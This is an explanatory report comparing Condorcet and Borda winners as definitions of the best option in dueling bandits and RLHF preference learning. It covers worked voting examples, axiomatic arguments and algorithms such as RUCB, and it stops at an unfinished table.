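# Condorcet and Borda winners in preference-based learning, and how far real datasets support them

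## What are Condorcet and Borda winners?

A Condorcet winner is an option that more than half of the judgments favour when it is compared with any one of the others. A Borda winner is an option with the highest average chance of beating a rival. Both ideas come from eighteenth-century French arguments about how to run elections, and machine learning researchers now also use them as competing definitions of "the best option" for systems that learn from comparisons. The two definitions can pick the same option or different ones, and sometimes there is no Condorcet winner.

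Learning from comparisons means working out which option is best from judgments of the form "A is better than B", without numerical scores. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that in many applications people can pick the better of two things even when quality is hard or impossible to measure numerically. In the simplest version of the problem, the dueling bandit, a learner chooses two options from a fixed list in each round and finds out only which one won. (The options are called "arms" because a "bandit" is a slot machine.) In preference-based reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from comparisons between actions or whole courses of action instead of from numerical rewards. Two research groups introduced this approach independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning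 from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, grew out of it and became a standard way to train language models. Usually, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model (a function that gives each response a score) to those choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

With numerical rewards, the best option is the one with the highest expected reward. Comparisons only give pairwise results, some of which conflict, so we have to choose a rule for picking a winner from them.

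### The preference matrix and the two definitions

Suppose there are n options. Write P(i,j) for the probability that option i wins a comparison with option j, and arrange these numbers in a table with one row and one column per option. This table is the preference matrix. Since one of the two must win,

P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1,

so the entries above the diagonal fix the ones below it. Where people can declare a tie, the usual convention gives half a win to each side, which on average comes to the same thing as tossing a coin.

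The probability P(i,j) can reflect disagreement between people or noise, as when a single judge sees the same pair twice and answers differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines P(i,j) as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other, so 0.6 means that 60% of annotators do. The definitions below apply in both cases, although a 60–40 split between people is different from one person choosing the same response 60% of the time.

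Option i *beats* option j when P(i,j) is above one half. Voting theorists call this the majority relation. A Condorcet winner is then an option c with

P(c,j) > 1/2 for every other option j.

In the matrix, that is a row in which every entry (leaving out the option's comparison with itself) exceeds one half.

The Borda score of an option is the average of its row:

Borda(i) = [the sum of P(i,j) over every j other than i] / (n − 1).

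*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) describes the same quantity more concretely. The Borda score of option i is the probability that i wins a single comparison against another option chosen uniformly at random. A Borda winner is any option with the highest score.

Conventions for the Borda score vary slightly. Busa-Fekete and colleagues divide by n instead of n − 1 and count an option's comparison with itself as one half. This moves all the scores slightly toward the middle but doesn't change their order. In Halpern and colleagues' survey, the random rival is drawn from the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. If that distribution favours some rivals, the order of the scores can change, and so can the winner. "Borda score" below means the uniform version unless otherwise noted.

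Both definitions use the same table, but the Condorcet winner depends only on which side of one half each entry falls. Raising a winning entry from 0.51 to 0.99 therefore doesn't change the Condorcet winner, but it raises that option's Borda score by 0.48/(n − 1), since the score averages over n − 1 contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the same difference in elections, where Condorcet's method counts races won and Borda's also takes the margins into account.

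### Why points for rank come to the same thing

The Borda count looks different in elections, where it uses rankings instead of head-to-head contests. Each voter ranks all n candidates, and a candidate gets n − 1 points for each first place, n − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last. The candidate with the highest total wins.

They are there implicitly. A candidate's points on a single ballot equal the number of rivals below that candidate on the ballot. First place out of four earns three points, and it also amounts to three pairwise votes, one against each of the others. Add this up over all m voters, and a candidate's total number of points equals the total number of votes that candidate would collect across all of the two-way contests. Each candidate takes part in n − 1 contests with m votes at stake in each, so

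Borda(i) = points(i) / [m × (n − 1)].

Jean-Charles de Borda proved the equivalence himself. His example in *On elections by ballot* has 21 voters and three candidates, with 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. A gets 37 points, B 42 and C 47. Their votes across the pairwise contests total 16, 21 and 26. Each total is 21 lower than the candidate's points because Borda's scale starts at 1 instead of 0, which adds one point per ballot. The candidates' average win probabilities are about 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62.

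Under the ordinary method, in which each elector names a single favourite, A would have won that election with eight votes, because the other thirteen electors, who all put A last, split seven to six between B and C. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

Borda recommended the ranking form over the pairwise one because the number of separate contests becomes unmanageable as candidates are added. Machine learning mostly starts from pairwise comparisons, since an annotator can easily compare two responses to a prompt but won't rank ten thousand. When annotators do rank a handful of responses, developers often split the ranking into pairs anyway. The pairwise form is also more general, since it applies to any preference matrix, including one that no set of consistent rankings could have produced.

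### Five people, three colours

The two winners can come apart with as few as three options. (With two they can't: each option's Borda score is just its chance of beating the other.) Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The preference matrix, with row against column, is:

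| | vs red | vs green | vs blue | Borda score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Green | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 6 |

Blue beats both red and green by 60 to 40. Both entries in its row are above one half, so blue is the Condorcet winner. Blue is also the first choice of a majority, and any such option is a Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner doesn't need a majority of first choices. In Borda's example, only six of the 21 electors put C first, the fewest for any candidate, yet C beats each of the others by 13 to 8.

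Red is the Borda winner. It loses to blue, 0.4 to 0.6, but beats green unanimously, so its average score is 0.7. Blue beats both red and green, but only by 0.6 to 0.4, so its average score is 0.6.

Red leads because all three of blue's supporters rank red second, which gives it three points, while both of red's supporters rank blue last, which gives it none. Voting theorists still disagree about whether the "best" option is red, which is acceptable to everyone, or blue, which most voters rank first.

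### Three people, no Condorcet winner

Now take three people, Ana, Bob and Carla, and the same three colours (this example is also from Maura-Rivero and colleagues):

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each colour wins one contest by two votes to one and loses another by the same margin. No row of the matrix has all its entries above one half, so there is no Condorcet winner.

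Each of the three people has a consistent ranking from best to worst. The cycle appears only in the majority relation that combines their rankings. This is called Condorcet's paradox, and how often such cycles occur in real data is an empirical question.

The three colours tie on Borda score. Each has one first place, one second and one third, for a total of three points, and an average win probability of (2/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.5. All three are therefore Borda winners, and choosing one would require a tie-breaking rule based on something other than these preferences.

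That three-way tie comes from the symmetry of the example, and a cycle can also have a single Borda winner. Suppose red beats blue with probability 0.9, blue beats green with probability 0.6, and green beats red with probability 0.6. This is still a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. But the Borda scores are now 0.65 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.35 for blue, so red is the only Borda winner.

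### What exists, and what is unique

There can be at most one Condorcet winner. If c and d were both Condorcet winners, P(c,d) and P(d,c) would both exceed one half, which is impossible because they add up to 1. But there may be none, as in the three-colour cycle. Even without a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner if two options each beat all the others but split 50–50 against each other.

A Condorcet winner is guaranteed to be unique only if the definition requires its entries to exceed one half. Some definitions also allow entries of exactly one half, in which case both options in the dead heat qualify. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) notes in a footnote that there might be several Condorcet winners once a comparison can end in indifference. This report uses the strict definition.

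Unlike a Condorcet winner, a Borda winner always exists, because any finite list of scores has a largest member. However, two or more options can share the highest score. Jamieson and colleagues emphasise that a Borda winner exists for every possible preference matrix, but in the same paper they assume that it is unique, which depends on the data.

The theorem requires a finite set of options and a complete matrix. With infinitely many options, the scores could keep rising without reaching a maximum. If nobody has compared option i with option j, then P(i,j) is unknown, and so are the Borda scores of both options unless someone assumes a value for it. A Borda winner can therefore exist even when there are too few comparisons to identify it. By contrast, if there is no Condorcet winner, collecting more data on the same options will not produce one.

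A Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, even when, like blue, it doesn't have the highest. The two sides' shares in each contest add up to 1, so the Borda scores of all the options average exactly one half. A Condorcet winner's score is an average of shares that are all above one half, so it is above one half too.

### Borda and Condorcet

Borda was a French mathematician and naval engineer. His memoir on voting appeared in the Royal Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, which was published in 1784. In a footnote, he claimed to have presented its ideas in June 1770, but according to a history from the Mathematical Association of America, no archival evidence of that presentation has been found. The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and the Academy's permanent secretary, published his own treatment of voting in 1785. Ramon Llull had described elections by pairwise contest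 in the thirteenth century, and Nicholas of Cusa had proposed a points-for-rank system in the fifteenth, but later writers forgot their work.

Condorcet agreed with Borda that voters should rank all the candidates and that these rankings should be used to compare candidates in pairs. But he objected to adding up votes from different contests, and wanted the decision to depend on who won each contest. In Borda's own example, candidate C wins by either method, so it does not show how the two methods can disagree. Barnett (2020), in *The French Connection*, notes that Borda never remarked on C's two head-to-head victories.

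## When do the two winners differ, and which has the better claim?

In Borda's own example both methods picked the same candidate, but in the example of five people choosing a colour they picked different winners. Whether the two winners can differ depends on how regular the preference matrix is. Researchers often assume some regularity because it lets an algorithm learn about one pair of options from the results of other pairs. The usual assumptions are nested, so a matrix that satisfies one also satisfies every weaker one.

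### From Bradley–Terry scores to no restriction

| Assumption | What it requires | A matrix that meets it but not the assumption above |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | P(i,j) is the logistic function of s(i) − s(j), where s is a hidden score | – |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If i is at least as good as j, and j as k, then P(i,k) is at least the larger of P(i,j) and P(j,k) | a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 0.7 |
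| Complete majority order | If i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by some margin | a beats b at 0.9, b beats c at 0.9, a beats c at 0.51 |
| A Condorcet winner exists | One option beats all the others | a beats b, c and d, which form a cycle |
| No restriction | P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1 | The three-colour cycle |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a beats c are the odds that a beats b multiplied by the odds that b beats c. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.7 each, both odds are 7 to 3, so a must beat c with odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.84. Strong stochastic transitivity only requires that probability to be at least 0.7. Every Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies this weaker condition, because the gap in scores between the first and third options is at least as large as either of the two gaps that make it up.

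A complete majority order ranks the options from best to worst, with the Condorcet winner first. It puts no condition on the size of the wins, and the literature usually derives it from "weak stochastic transitivity". Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe an intermediate assumption, in which the margin of i over k (the amount by which P(i,k) exceeds one half) may be up to γ times smaller than the larger of the other two margins. Setting γ = 1 gives the strong version. The 0.9, 0.9, 0.51 matrix in the table needs a γ of at least 40.

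The next step down is a big one. As *ANACONDA* (2022) points out, the matrices with a Condorcet winner are a much larger class than those with a complete order. With ten options there are 45 contests, and the existence of a Condorcet winner constrains only nine of them. (All of this assumes that there are no exact ties.)

Real data often violates the convenient assumption of strong stochastic transitivity. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) reports that γ had to be above 1 for every problem in its experiments, which compared ways of ranking search results.

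### Why strong transitivity makes the winners agree

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives a short proof that compares how the Condorcet winner c and any other option i do against each third option j.

- If i is at least as good as j, then c, i and j are in descending order, and strong transitivity gives P(c,j) ≥ P(i,j).
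- If j beats i, then P(i,j) is below one half, while P(c,j) is above it.

So c does at least as well as i against every third option. That leaves the contest between c and i, which c wins. Adding everything up,

Borda(c) − Borda(i) ≥ [2P(c,i) − 1] / (n − 1) > 0.

This makes c the only Borda winner. The proof applies strong transitivity only to trios with c at the top, so the result holds however irregular the contests among the other options are.

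In other words, every other option loses to c by its largest margin, which *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) lists as a consequence of the assumption. The winners can differ only if some rival beats a third option by more than c does, and the extra margins outweigh c's advantages elsewhere. In the colour example, red beats green by 0.4 more than blue does, while blue leads red by only 0.2 head to head, so red has the higher average.

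### An extreme case

Jamieson and colleagues give an example that pulls the two winners about as far apart as they can go. Option c beats every other option with probability 0.51. Option b loses to c, winning with probability 0.49, but beats everything else with certainty. With ten options,

Borda(b) = (8 × 1 + 0.49) / 9 ≈ 0.94

Borda(c) = (9 × 0.51) / 9 = 0.51.

Strong transitivity fails badly here. It would require c to beat the other eight every time, since c beats b and b always beats them.

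Jamieson and colleagues think b should clearly win. They suggest imagining the options as T-shirt designs, with users picking the better of two. But the same matrix can describe quite different situations.

These numbers could come from a divided group in which 51% of people rank c first and b second, while the other 49% rank b first and c last. Choosing b then overrides the first choice of a majority, and choosing c gives almost half the group its last choice. The same numbers could also come from a single inconsistent judge who always prefers b to the other eight options but chooses almost at random whenever c is in the pair. The case for b seems stronger here than in the divided group, because there is no majority to override and the 0.51 mostly reflects the judge's inability to place c.

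The gap between the two winners can also be small. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the options are ways of assigning candidates to jobs. The Borda winner scores 0.64 and the Condorcet winner 0.615.

### The case for the Condorcet winner

If a group with a Condorcet winner picks anything else, more than half of its members would vote to replace that choice with the Condorcet winner. CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a page from an online voting service, starts from the intuition that a winner shouldn't lose a head-to-head contest with another candidate.

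A theorem also supports Condorcet's criterion, which applies majority rule to every pair of options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when a voter switches sides. Maskin recounts this result in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024).

A second argument is that losing options can't overturn a Condorcet winner. Removing one just deletes a contest that the winner had won, and adding another option that loses to the winner changes nothing. Borda winners lack this protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

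| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. B wins the Borda count by 44 points to C's 38. But every voter ranks D below B, and removing D makes C the Borda winner too, by 24 points to 23, even though no voter has changed their ranking of B and C. According to *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024), the Borda count can be immune to such reversals only where voters' rankings are so restricted that at most two options are ever anyone's first choice.

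A Condorcet winner loses that status if a new option beats it head-to-head. If there is no Condorcet winner, the criterion doesn't determine a choice.

### The case for the Borda winner

In the same election, B loses to C by a single vote but beats D by 21 to 0. Condorcet's criterion counts these as one loss and one win. If one voter who ranks C immediately above B swapped them, B would become the Condorcet winner, but B's Borda score would rise only from 44 to 45 and C's would fall only from 38 to 37.

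This matters more when we have to estimate the probabilities from a sample. In the ten-option example, if each pair gets 100 independent comparisons, each of c's nine estimated probabilities has about a 54% chance of being above one half. The chance that all nine are is about 0.4%, so we would almost never recognise c as the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores of b and c are much easier to tell apart, because they differ by 0.43 and the standard error of each estimate is below 0.02. Jamieson and colleagues make this argument for Borda in general terms, but it depends on the gap between the scores. Two options with nearly equal Borda scores are also hard to tell apart.

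The Borda count also has axiomatic support. In 1974 Peyton Young characterised it using a consistency condition, which requires that an option that comes top in each of several separate groups also comes top when the groups combine. Condorcet winners satisfy this condition, since a majority in every group is a majority overall. Rules that choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists can still violate it, but only when at least one group has no Condorcet winner.

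The two earlier colour examples, when combined, show that adding people whose preferences balance out can change the Condorcet winner without changing the Borda winner. Among the original five people, blue beats both red and green. We then add Ana, Bob and Carla, whose preferences form a symmetrical cycle, and three more people with the same rankings as theirs. These six people give no colour an overall advantage, yet red now beats blue by 6 to 5 and green by 7 to 4, so red replaces blue as the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda count, each colour gains six points, so red keeps its one-point lead over blue.

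The mathematician Donald Saari based a defence of Borda on symmetries like this one. *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements* quotes Dana Mackenzie's summary of it from *SIAM News* in 2000. People who think a symmetrical cycle should count as a tie have a reason to use a method based on positions in the rankings, while those who think two exactly opposite rankings should cancel out have a reason to use pairwise comparisons. Only the Borda count is both a positional method and a pairwise one.

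A supporter of Condorcet can reply that four of the six newcomers prefer red to blue, so cancelling them out discards real votes on that question. Mathias Risse argued in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* that Saari's objections to majority rule and the positive case for Borda both fail, and that neither camp has arguments that should convince the other. Saari responded in *Which is better* (2006), and the Stanford Encyclopedia still describes the debate as unsettled.

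### Does a third option carry information?

Maskin gives the most recent major axiomatic defence of Borda and directly addresses the problem that losing options can change the winner. The Borda count violates Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, which requires a group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y last, while 55% rank y first, x second and z last. With three, two and one points, x beats y by 245 to 210, although a majority puts y first. If the 45% now move z from second place to last, y beats x by 255 to 245, even though no voter has changed their ranking of x and y.

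Maskin thinks this is reasonable, because the position of z is evidence of how strongly people prefer x to y. Suppose an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the three options, and a voter's utilities for them are r, t and s, from highest to lowest. The gap between x and y is r − s if z is in the middle, but only r − t if z is last. So a voter who places something between x and y prefers one to the other more strongly, on average.

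Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's condition to let the number of options that each voter places between x and y affect the result. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests calling this "middle" independence. Only the Borda count satisfies the relaxed condition while also treating voters equally, treating options equally, ranking the options for every possible set of ballots, and meeting positive responsiveness, continuity and a mild form of Young's consistency.

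Maskin's conclusion depends on the exact list of conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs three-candidate rules that satisfy the relaxed condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that the conclusion holds for more than three candidates and a finite number of voters.

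The important condition in the dispute with Condorcet is that a rule must give an answer for every possible set of ballots. Majority rule satisfies all the other conditions, as Maskin notes, but fails this one because of cycles. Someone who can accept having no answer in a cycle can therefore reject the argument. A learning system that must return an answer can't do that, although it could use a different fallback. Maskin's inference about intensity is also open to question when the observer knows something about the options, such as that z is a near-copy of y.

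In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan tried to compare on a common scale how far majority rule overrides stronger minority preferences and how far Borda overrides majorities. They simulated 100,000 electorates for each combination of voters and candidates. Borda's average override was larger in every combination, from 1.1 times that of majority rule with three candidates and 51 voters to 3.1 times with ten candidates and three voters. But this isn't strong evidence for Condorcet, because the study gives both principles equal weight and uses Borda points to measure intensity. By the same method, plurality voting, which ignores everything below a voter's first choice, scores better than majority rule.

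### Black's compromise

In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the highest Borda score. Black's method picks blue in the five-person example. In the uneven colour cycle, which had no Condorcet winner, it picks red, the only Borda winner.

This rule follows majorities wherever they give a clear answer, and it always returns at least one option. But like the Condorcet winner, its choice can change when an entry near one half shifts slightly. In the ten-option example, it picks c, which has a Borda score of 0.51. If one of c's winning probabilities against the eight weaker options drops from 0.51 to 0.49, it picks b instead, which has a score of 0.94.

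Black's method also fails Young's consistency condition. It picks blue among the original five people and gives a three-way tie among the six newcomers, with blue as one of the joint winners. But it picks red alone when all eleven are combined.

### Neither rule measures how much people care

A probability of 0.9 can mean that nine people in ten prefer one option, each of them only slightly. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show what can go wrong. They consider a language model that can't tell three queries apart and has to answer all of them with the same strategy. Each query acts as a voter, ranking the strategies by how useful their answers are. Here is their example with specific numbers filled in:

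| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A beats both B and C on two of the three queries, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it is also the Borda winner. But C is the most useful overall, because it is nearly as good as the best answer on every query.

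If C's utility drops from 0.9 to 0.1 on every query, all the rankings stay the same, but C's total falls to 0.3 and A becomes the best choice. No rule that uses only these comparisons can choose correctly in both cases, however many comparisons we collect. Zhao and colleagues also bound the worst-case loss.

Borda maximises total utility if each voter's utilities fall in equal steps from one rank to the next, with the same step for everyone. Under that assumption, as Maskin observes, one person who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two people who rank y one place above x. Without it, the apparently easy verdict for b over c is less secure, because the same preference matrix can arise whether b or c provides far more total utility. If the 51% who rank c first care a great deal about getting it, and the other 49% are almost indifferent between all ten options, c provides far more than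 b. If instead the 51% like b almost as much as c, and the 49% care a great deal about avoiding c, b provides far more than c.

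## Why do bandit and reinforcement-learning algorithms need a winner?

A learning algorithm has to estimate the preference matrix, or at least the parts that matter, from comparisons it chooses itself. In a dueling bandit problem, each comparison can do some harm. For example, a search engine can compare two ranking methods by mixing their results into one list and recording which links a user clicks, but if either method is poor, the user gets a poor list. Researchers therefore often judge these algorithms by their regret, which is the total amount by which the options they chose fell short of the best one.

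In an ordinary bandit problem, options give numerical rewards, and the regret from choosing an option is the gap between its average reward and the highest average reward. Comparisons don't provide these rewards, so researchers must define the best option and how to measure distance from it before they can calculate an algorithm's regret or prove bounds on it.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose there is a Condorcet winner c, and the learner compares options i and j. The usual definition of regret for that round is the average margin by which c beats the two:

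Condorcet regret = [(P(c,i) − 1/2) + (P(c,j) − 1/2)] / 2.

This regret is zero only when the learner compares c with itself. That comparison gives the learner no new information, so it represents a learner that has stopped exploring and committed to c. The survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describes a "strong" regret, which counts only the worse of the two options, and a "weak" regret, which counts only the better one and is therefore zero for any pair that includes c.

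If the target is a Borda winner b, the shortfall is in Borda scores instead:

Borda regret = Borda(b) − [Borda(i) + Borda(j)] / 2.

The two definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. In the example of five people choosing a colour, blue was the Condorcet winner and red the Borda winner. A learner that settles on one colour pays this much in every later round:

| Colour it settles on | Condorcet regret | Borda regret |
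|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 0.1 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All five people prefer red to green, but Condorcet regret treats the two as equally bad because blue beats each of them by 60 to 40.

Without a Condorcet winner, there is no c to put into the first formula, and an arbitrary substitute doesn't work. Suppose we call red the best in the three-colour cycle. Green beats red with probability 2/3, so a learner that settles on green has a regret of −1/6 per round, which means it keeps doing better than the supposed best option.

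Sometimes the learner only has to identify the best option at the end, and we measure its performance by the number of comparisons it uses. This setting doesn't need a regret formula, but it still needs a definition of the best option.

### How one Condorcet algorithm works

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* introduced RUCB, an algorithm that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Earlier algorithms assumed more. Interleaved Filter needs a complete majority order and strong stochastic transitivity. Beat the Mean accepts a weaker form of transitivity, but its regret bound grows with the seventh power of γ, the factor by which the margins may fall short of strong transitivity. In the RUCB experiments, γ was 4.85 for a set of 16 search rankers, which multiplies the bound by about 63,000, and 47.3 for a set of 64, which multiplies it by about 530 billion.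 The user also has to supply γ in advance, and if the value is too low, Beat the Mean can settle on the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner.

RUCB keeps a count of how often each option has beaten each other option. In round t it does the following.

1. **It computes optimistic estimates.** If i and j have met N times and i has won w of those contests, the upper confidence bound on P(i,j) is U(i,j) = w/N + √(α ln t / N), where α is a constant above one half. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the pair meets more often and grows slowly while the pair is idle, so the algorithm never ignores a pair for good.
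2. **It picks a possible champion.** Option i could still be the Condorcet winner if U(i,j) is at least one half for every rival j. RUCB chooses at random among the options that pass this test. If none do, it chooses at random among all the options.
3. **It picks the strongest challenger.** This is the option with the highest upper bound on its chance of beating the champion. The champion itself is also a candidate, with a value of exactly one half, so it faces itself only when no rival has a higher bound.
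4. **It compares the two** and updates the counts.

Suppose i has won 40 of its 100 contests with j by round 1,000. With α = 0.51, the bonus is about 0.19, so U(i,j) is 0.59 and i is still a possible champion. If i has won 400 of 1,000 by round 10,000, the bonus is only 0.07, so U(i,j) is 0.47 and i is no longer a possible champion.

The proof that this works rests on the width of the confidence intervals. After an initial period, every true probability lies inside its interval with high probability. Suppose RUCB then makes some option i other than c the champion, with j as its challenger. For i to be champion, U(i,j) must be at least one half. For j to be the challenger, U(j,i) must be at least as high as U(c,i), which is itself at least P(c,i). So the interval for P(i,j) stretches from P(i,c) or lower up to one half or higher, and its width is at least P(c,i) − 1/2. But the width is also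 2√(α ln t / N), so

N ≤ 4α ln t / [P(c,i) − 1/2]².

A similar argument applies to the rounds in which c is champion and faces another option. The number of wasted comparisons therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that logarithm doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. In a growing share of rounds, RUCB picks c as both champion and challenger and incurs no regret. For n options and T rounds, Busa-Fekete and colleagues' survey gives the total regret as order n² + n log T.

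RUCB also did well in simulations with search rankers, where a Condorcet winner existed. Its final regret was a tenth to a fifth that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the better of the two earlier algorithms tested.

### What happens when there is no Condorcet winner

The proof relies on c always remaining a possible champion and beating every wrong champion. No option in a cycle meets either condition.

In the three-colour cycle, each colour loses to one of the others, so with enough comparisons every colour fails the champion test. RUCB then picks a colour at random. The strongest challenger is green if it picks red, blue if it picks green, and red if it picks blue. RUCB keeps making these three comparisons and never settles on one colour. Picking at random works worse with more options, because the pick can be an option that loses to almost all the others.

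Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulation in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*. They deliberately chose five rankers with no Condorcet winner from a search dataset and simulated comparisons using the estimated preference matrix. Condorcet regret would have been undefined, so they measured regret against the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. RUCB's regret grew linearly, meaning that it added about the same amount of regret per round however long it ran. An algorithm they had designed to find Copeland winners had the lowest regret of the six they tested.

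Zoghi and colleagues also ran a version with rankers that did have a Condorcet winner, and RUCB did almost as well as their own algorithm. This makes it fairly clear that the missing winner caused the failure. But they chose the five rankers because these had no Condorcet winner, so the simulation doesn't show how often the problem arises.

### The Borda reduction

Any ordinary bandit algorithm can find a Borda winner if comparisons are turned into rewards. Each time the algorithm tries option i, it compares i with a rival drawn uniformly at random, and a win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. The expected reward is i's Borda score. This method, called the Borda reduction, works for every preference matrix, including cyclic ones.

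The RUCB paper treated this as a reason to concentrate on Condorcet winners, since the Borda problem seemed to be solved already. Jamieson and colleagues disagreed, and worked out what the reduction costs. To find the Borda winner b with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of comparisons of roughly

log(1/δ) × [the sum of 1/(Borda(b) − Borda(i))² over every other option i].

A rival whose score is 0.1 lower contributes 100 to the sum, and one whose score is 0.01 lower contributes 10,000.

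They also proved a matching lower bound. If there are at least four options, all the win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and δ is at most 0.15, then any algorithm that reliably finds Borda winners needs on average at least 1/90 of that sum times log(1/(2δ)) comparisons. So unless the learner knows something about the matrix, choosing comparisons more cleverly can't do much better than picking rivals at random.

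Knowing the structure of the preference matrix can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to find the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues compare two matrices with n options and essentially the same gaps between Borda scores, where the gap between the top two options is proportional to 1/n. In the first matrix, that gap comes from a few contests in which the top two perform very differently. In the second, it comes from tiny differences spread over all the contests. A learner that knows the entries of the matrix, but not which row belongs to which option, can solve the first problem with about n log n comparisons by discarding the weak options and then focusing on the few contests that separate the top two. The second problem still takes at least about n² comparisons. Jamieson and colleagues found the first pattern in two search datasets and designed an algorithm to exploit it.

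### Which winner is easier to find?

The best earlier guarantee for finding a Condorcet winner was a similar sum, with the head-to-head margin P(c,i) − 1/2 in place of the gap in Borda scores. Either winner can be the one that takes fewer comparisons to find.

In the extreme ten-option example, c beats every other option with probability 0.51, while b always beats the other eight. Each of c's nine margins is 0.01, so the Condorcet sum is 9 × 10,000 = 90,000. If the eight weak options are evenly matched with one another, the Borda sum is only about 37.

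With 100 options in a strict order, where the better option in each pair wins with probability 0.6, the Condorcet sum is 99 × 100 = 9,900. Neighbouring Borda scores differ by only about 0.002, so the Borda sum is about 400,000. The Condorcet sum grows in proportion to the number of options, n, and the Borda sum in proportion to n². The same option wins by both definitions here, so if the matrix is known to be this regular, a learner could save many comparisons by looking for a Condorcet winner.

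*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* showed in 2026 that the earlier Condorcet guarantee can be far from the best possible. An algorithm can establish that an option c is the Condorcet winner by checking that c beats every other option. If a Condorcet winner exists, the algorithm can instead rule out each of the other options by finding some rival that beats it.

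The second route requires comparisons at two stages. For each option, the learner must first search for a rival that beats it (exploration) and then confirm the result with the required confidence (certification). A rival that wins by a wide margin takes few comparisons to confirm, but there may be only one such rival among many options. Rivals that win narrowly may be easier to find but take more comparisons to confirm. The new algorithm finds the best balance without advance knowledge of the matrix, and the paper's lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better.

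For example, suppose that c beats each of nine other options with probability 0.51, and that each of those nine beats four of the other eight with probability 0.9 and loses to the remaining four with probability 0.9. At 95% confidence, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the old guarantee is about 270,000 comparisons and the new one is about 900. The earlier ten-option example allows no such saving, because only c beats b, and just barely.

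The saving depends heavily on assuming that a winner exists. Suppose c loses to one of the nine, beating it with probability only 0.49. Each of the nine still loses to at least one option, so an algorithm that takes the second route could name c without discovering that c also loses.

### Preferences that change over time

All of this assumes a fixed preference matrix, which researchers call the stochastic setting. In the adversarial setting, the matrix can change in any way from round to round. In 2026, Akash and colleagues designed algorithms that handle both settings without advance information about which one applies. Their learner shows m options at once and receives only the winner as feedback.

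For Condorcet winners, the paper proposes MetaDueling, which fills the m places with copies of just two options, so that the result is a two-way comparison, and passes it to an existing dueling bandit algorithm. For Borda winners, the paper proposes SA-MiDEX, which first assumes that preferences are fixed and eliminates options one by one. If the results drift too much, SA-MiDEX switches permanently to a method built for changing preferences.

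In the table, Δ is the gap between the winner and another option, measured by head-to-head margin for Condorcet and by Borda score for Borda. Sums run over the other options, and constants are left out.

| | Condorcet | Borda |
|---|---|---|
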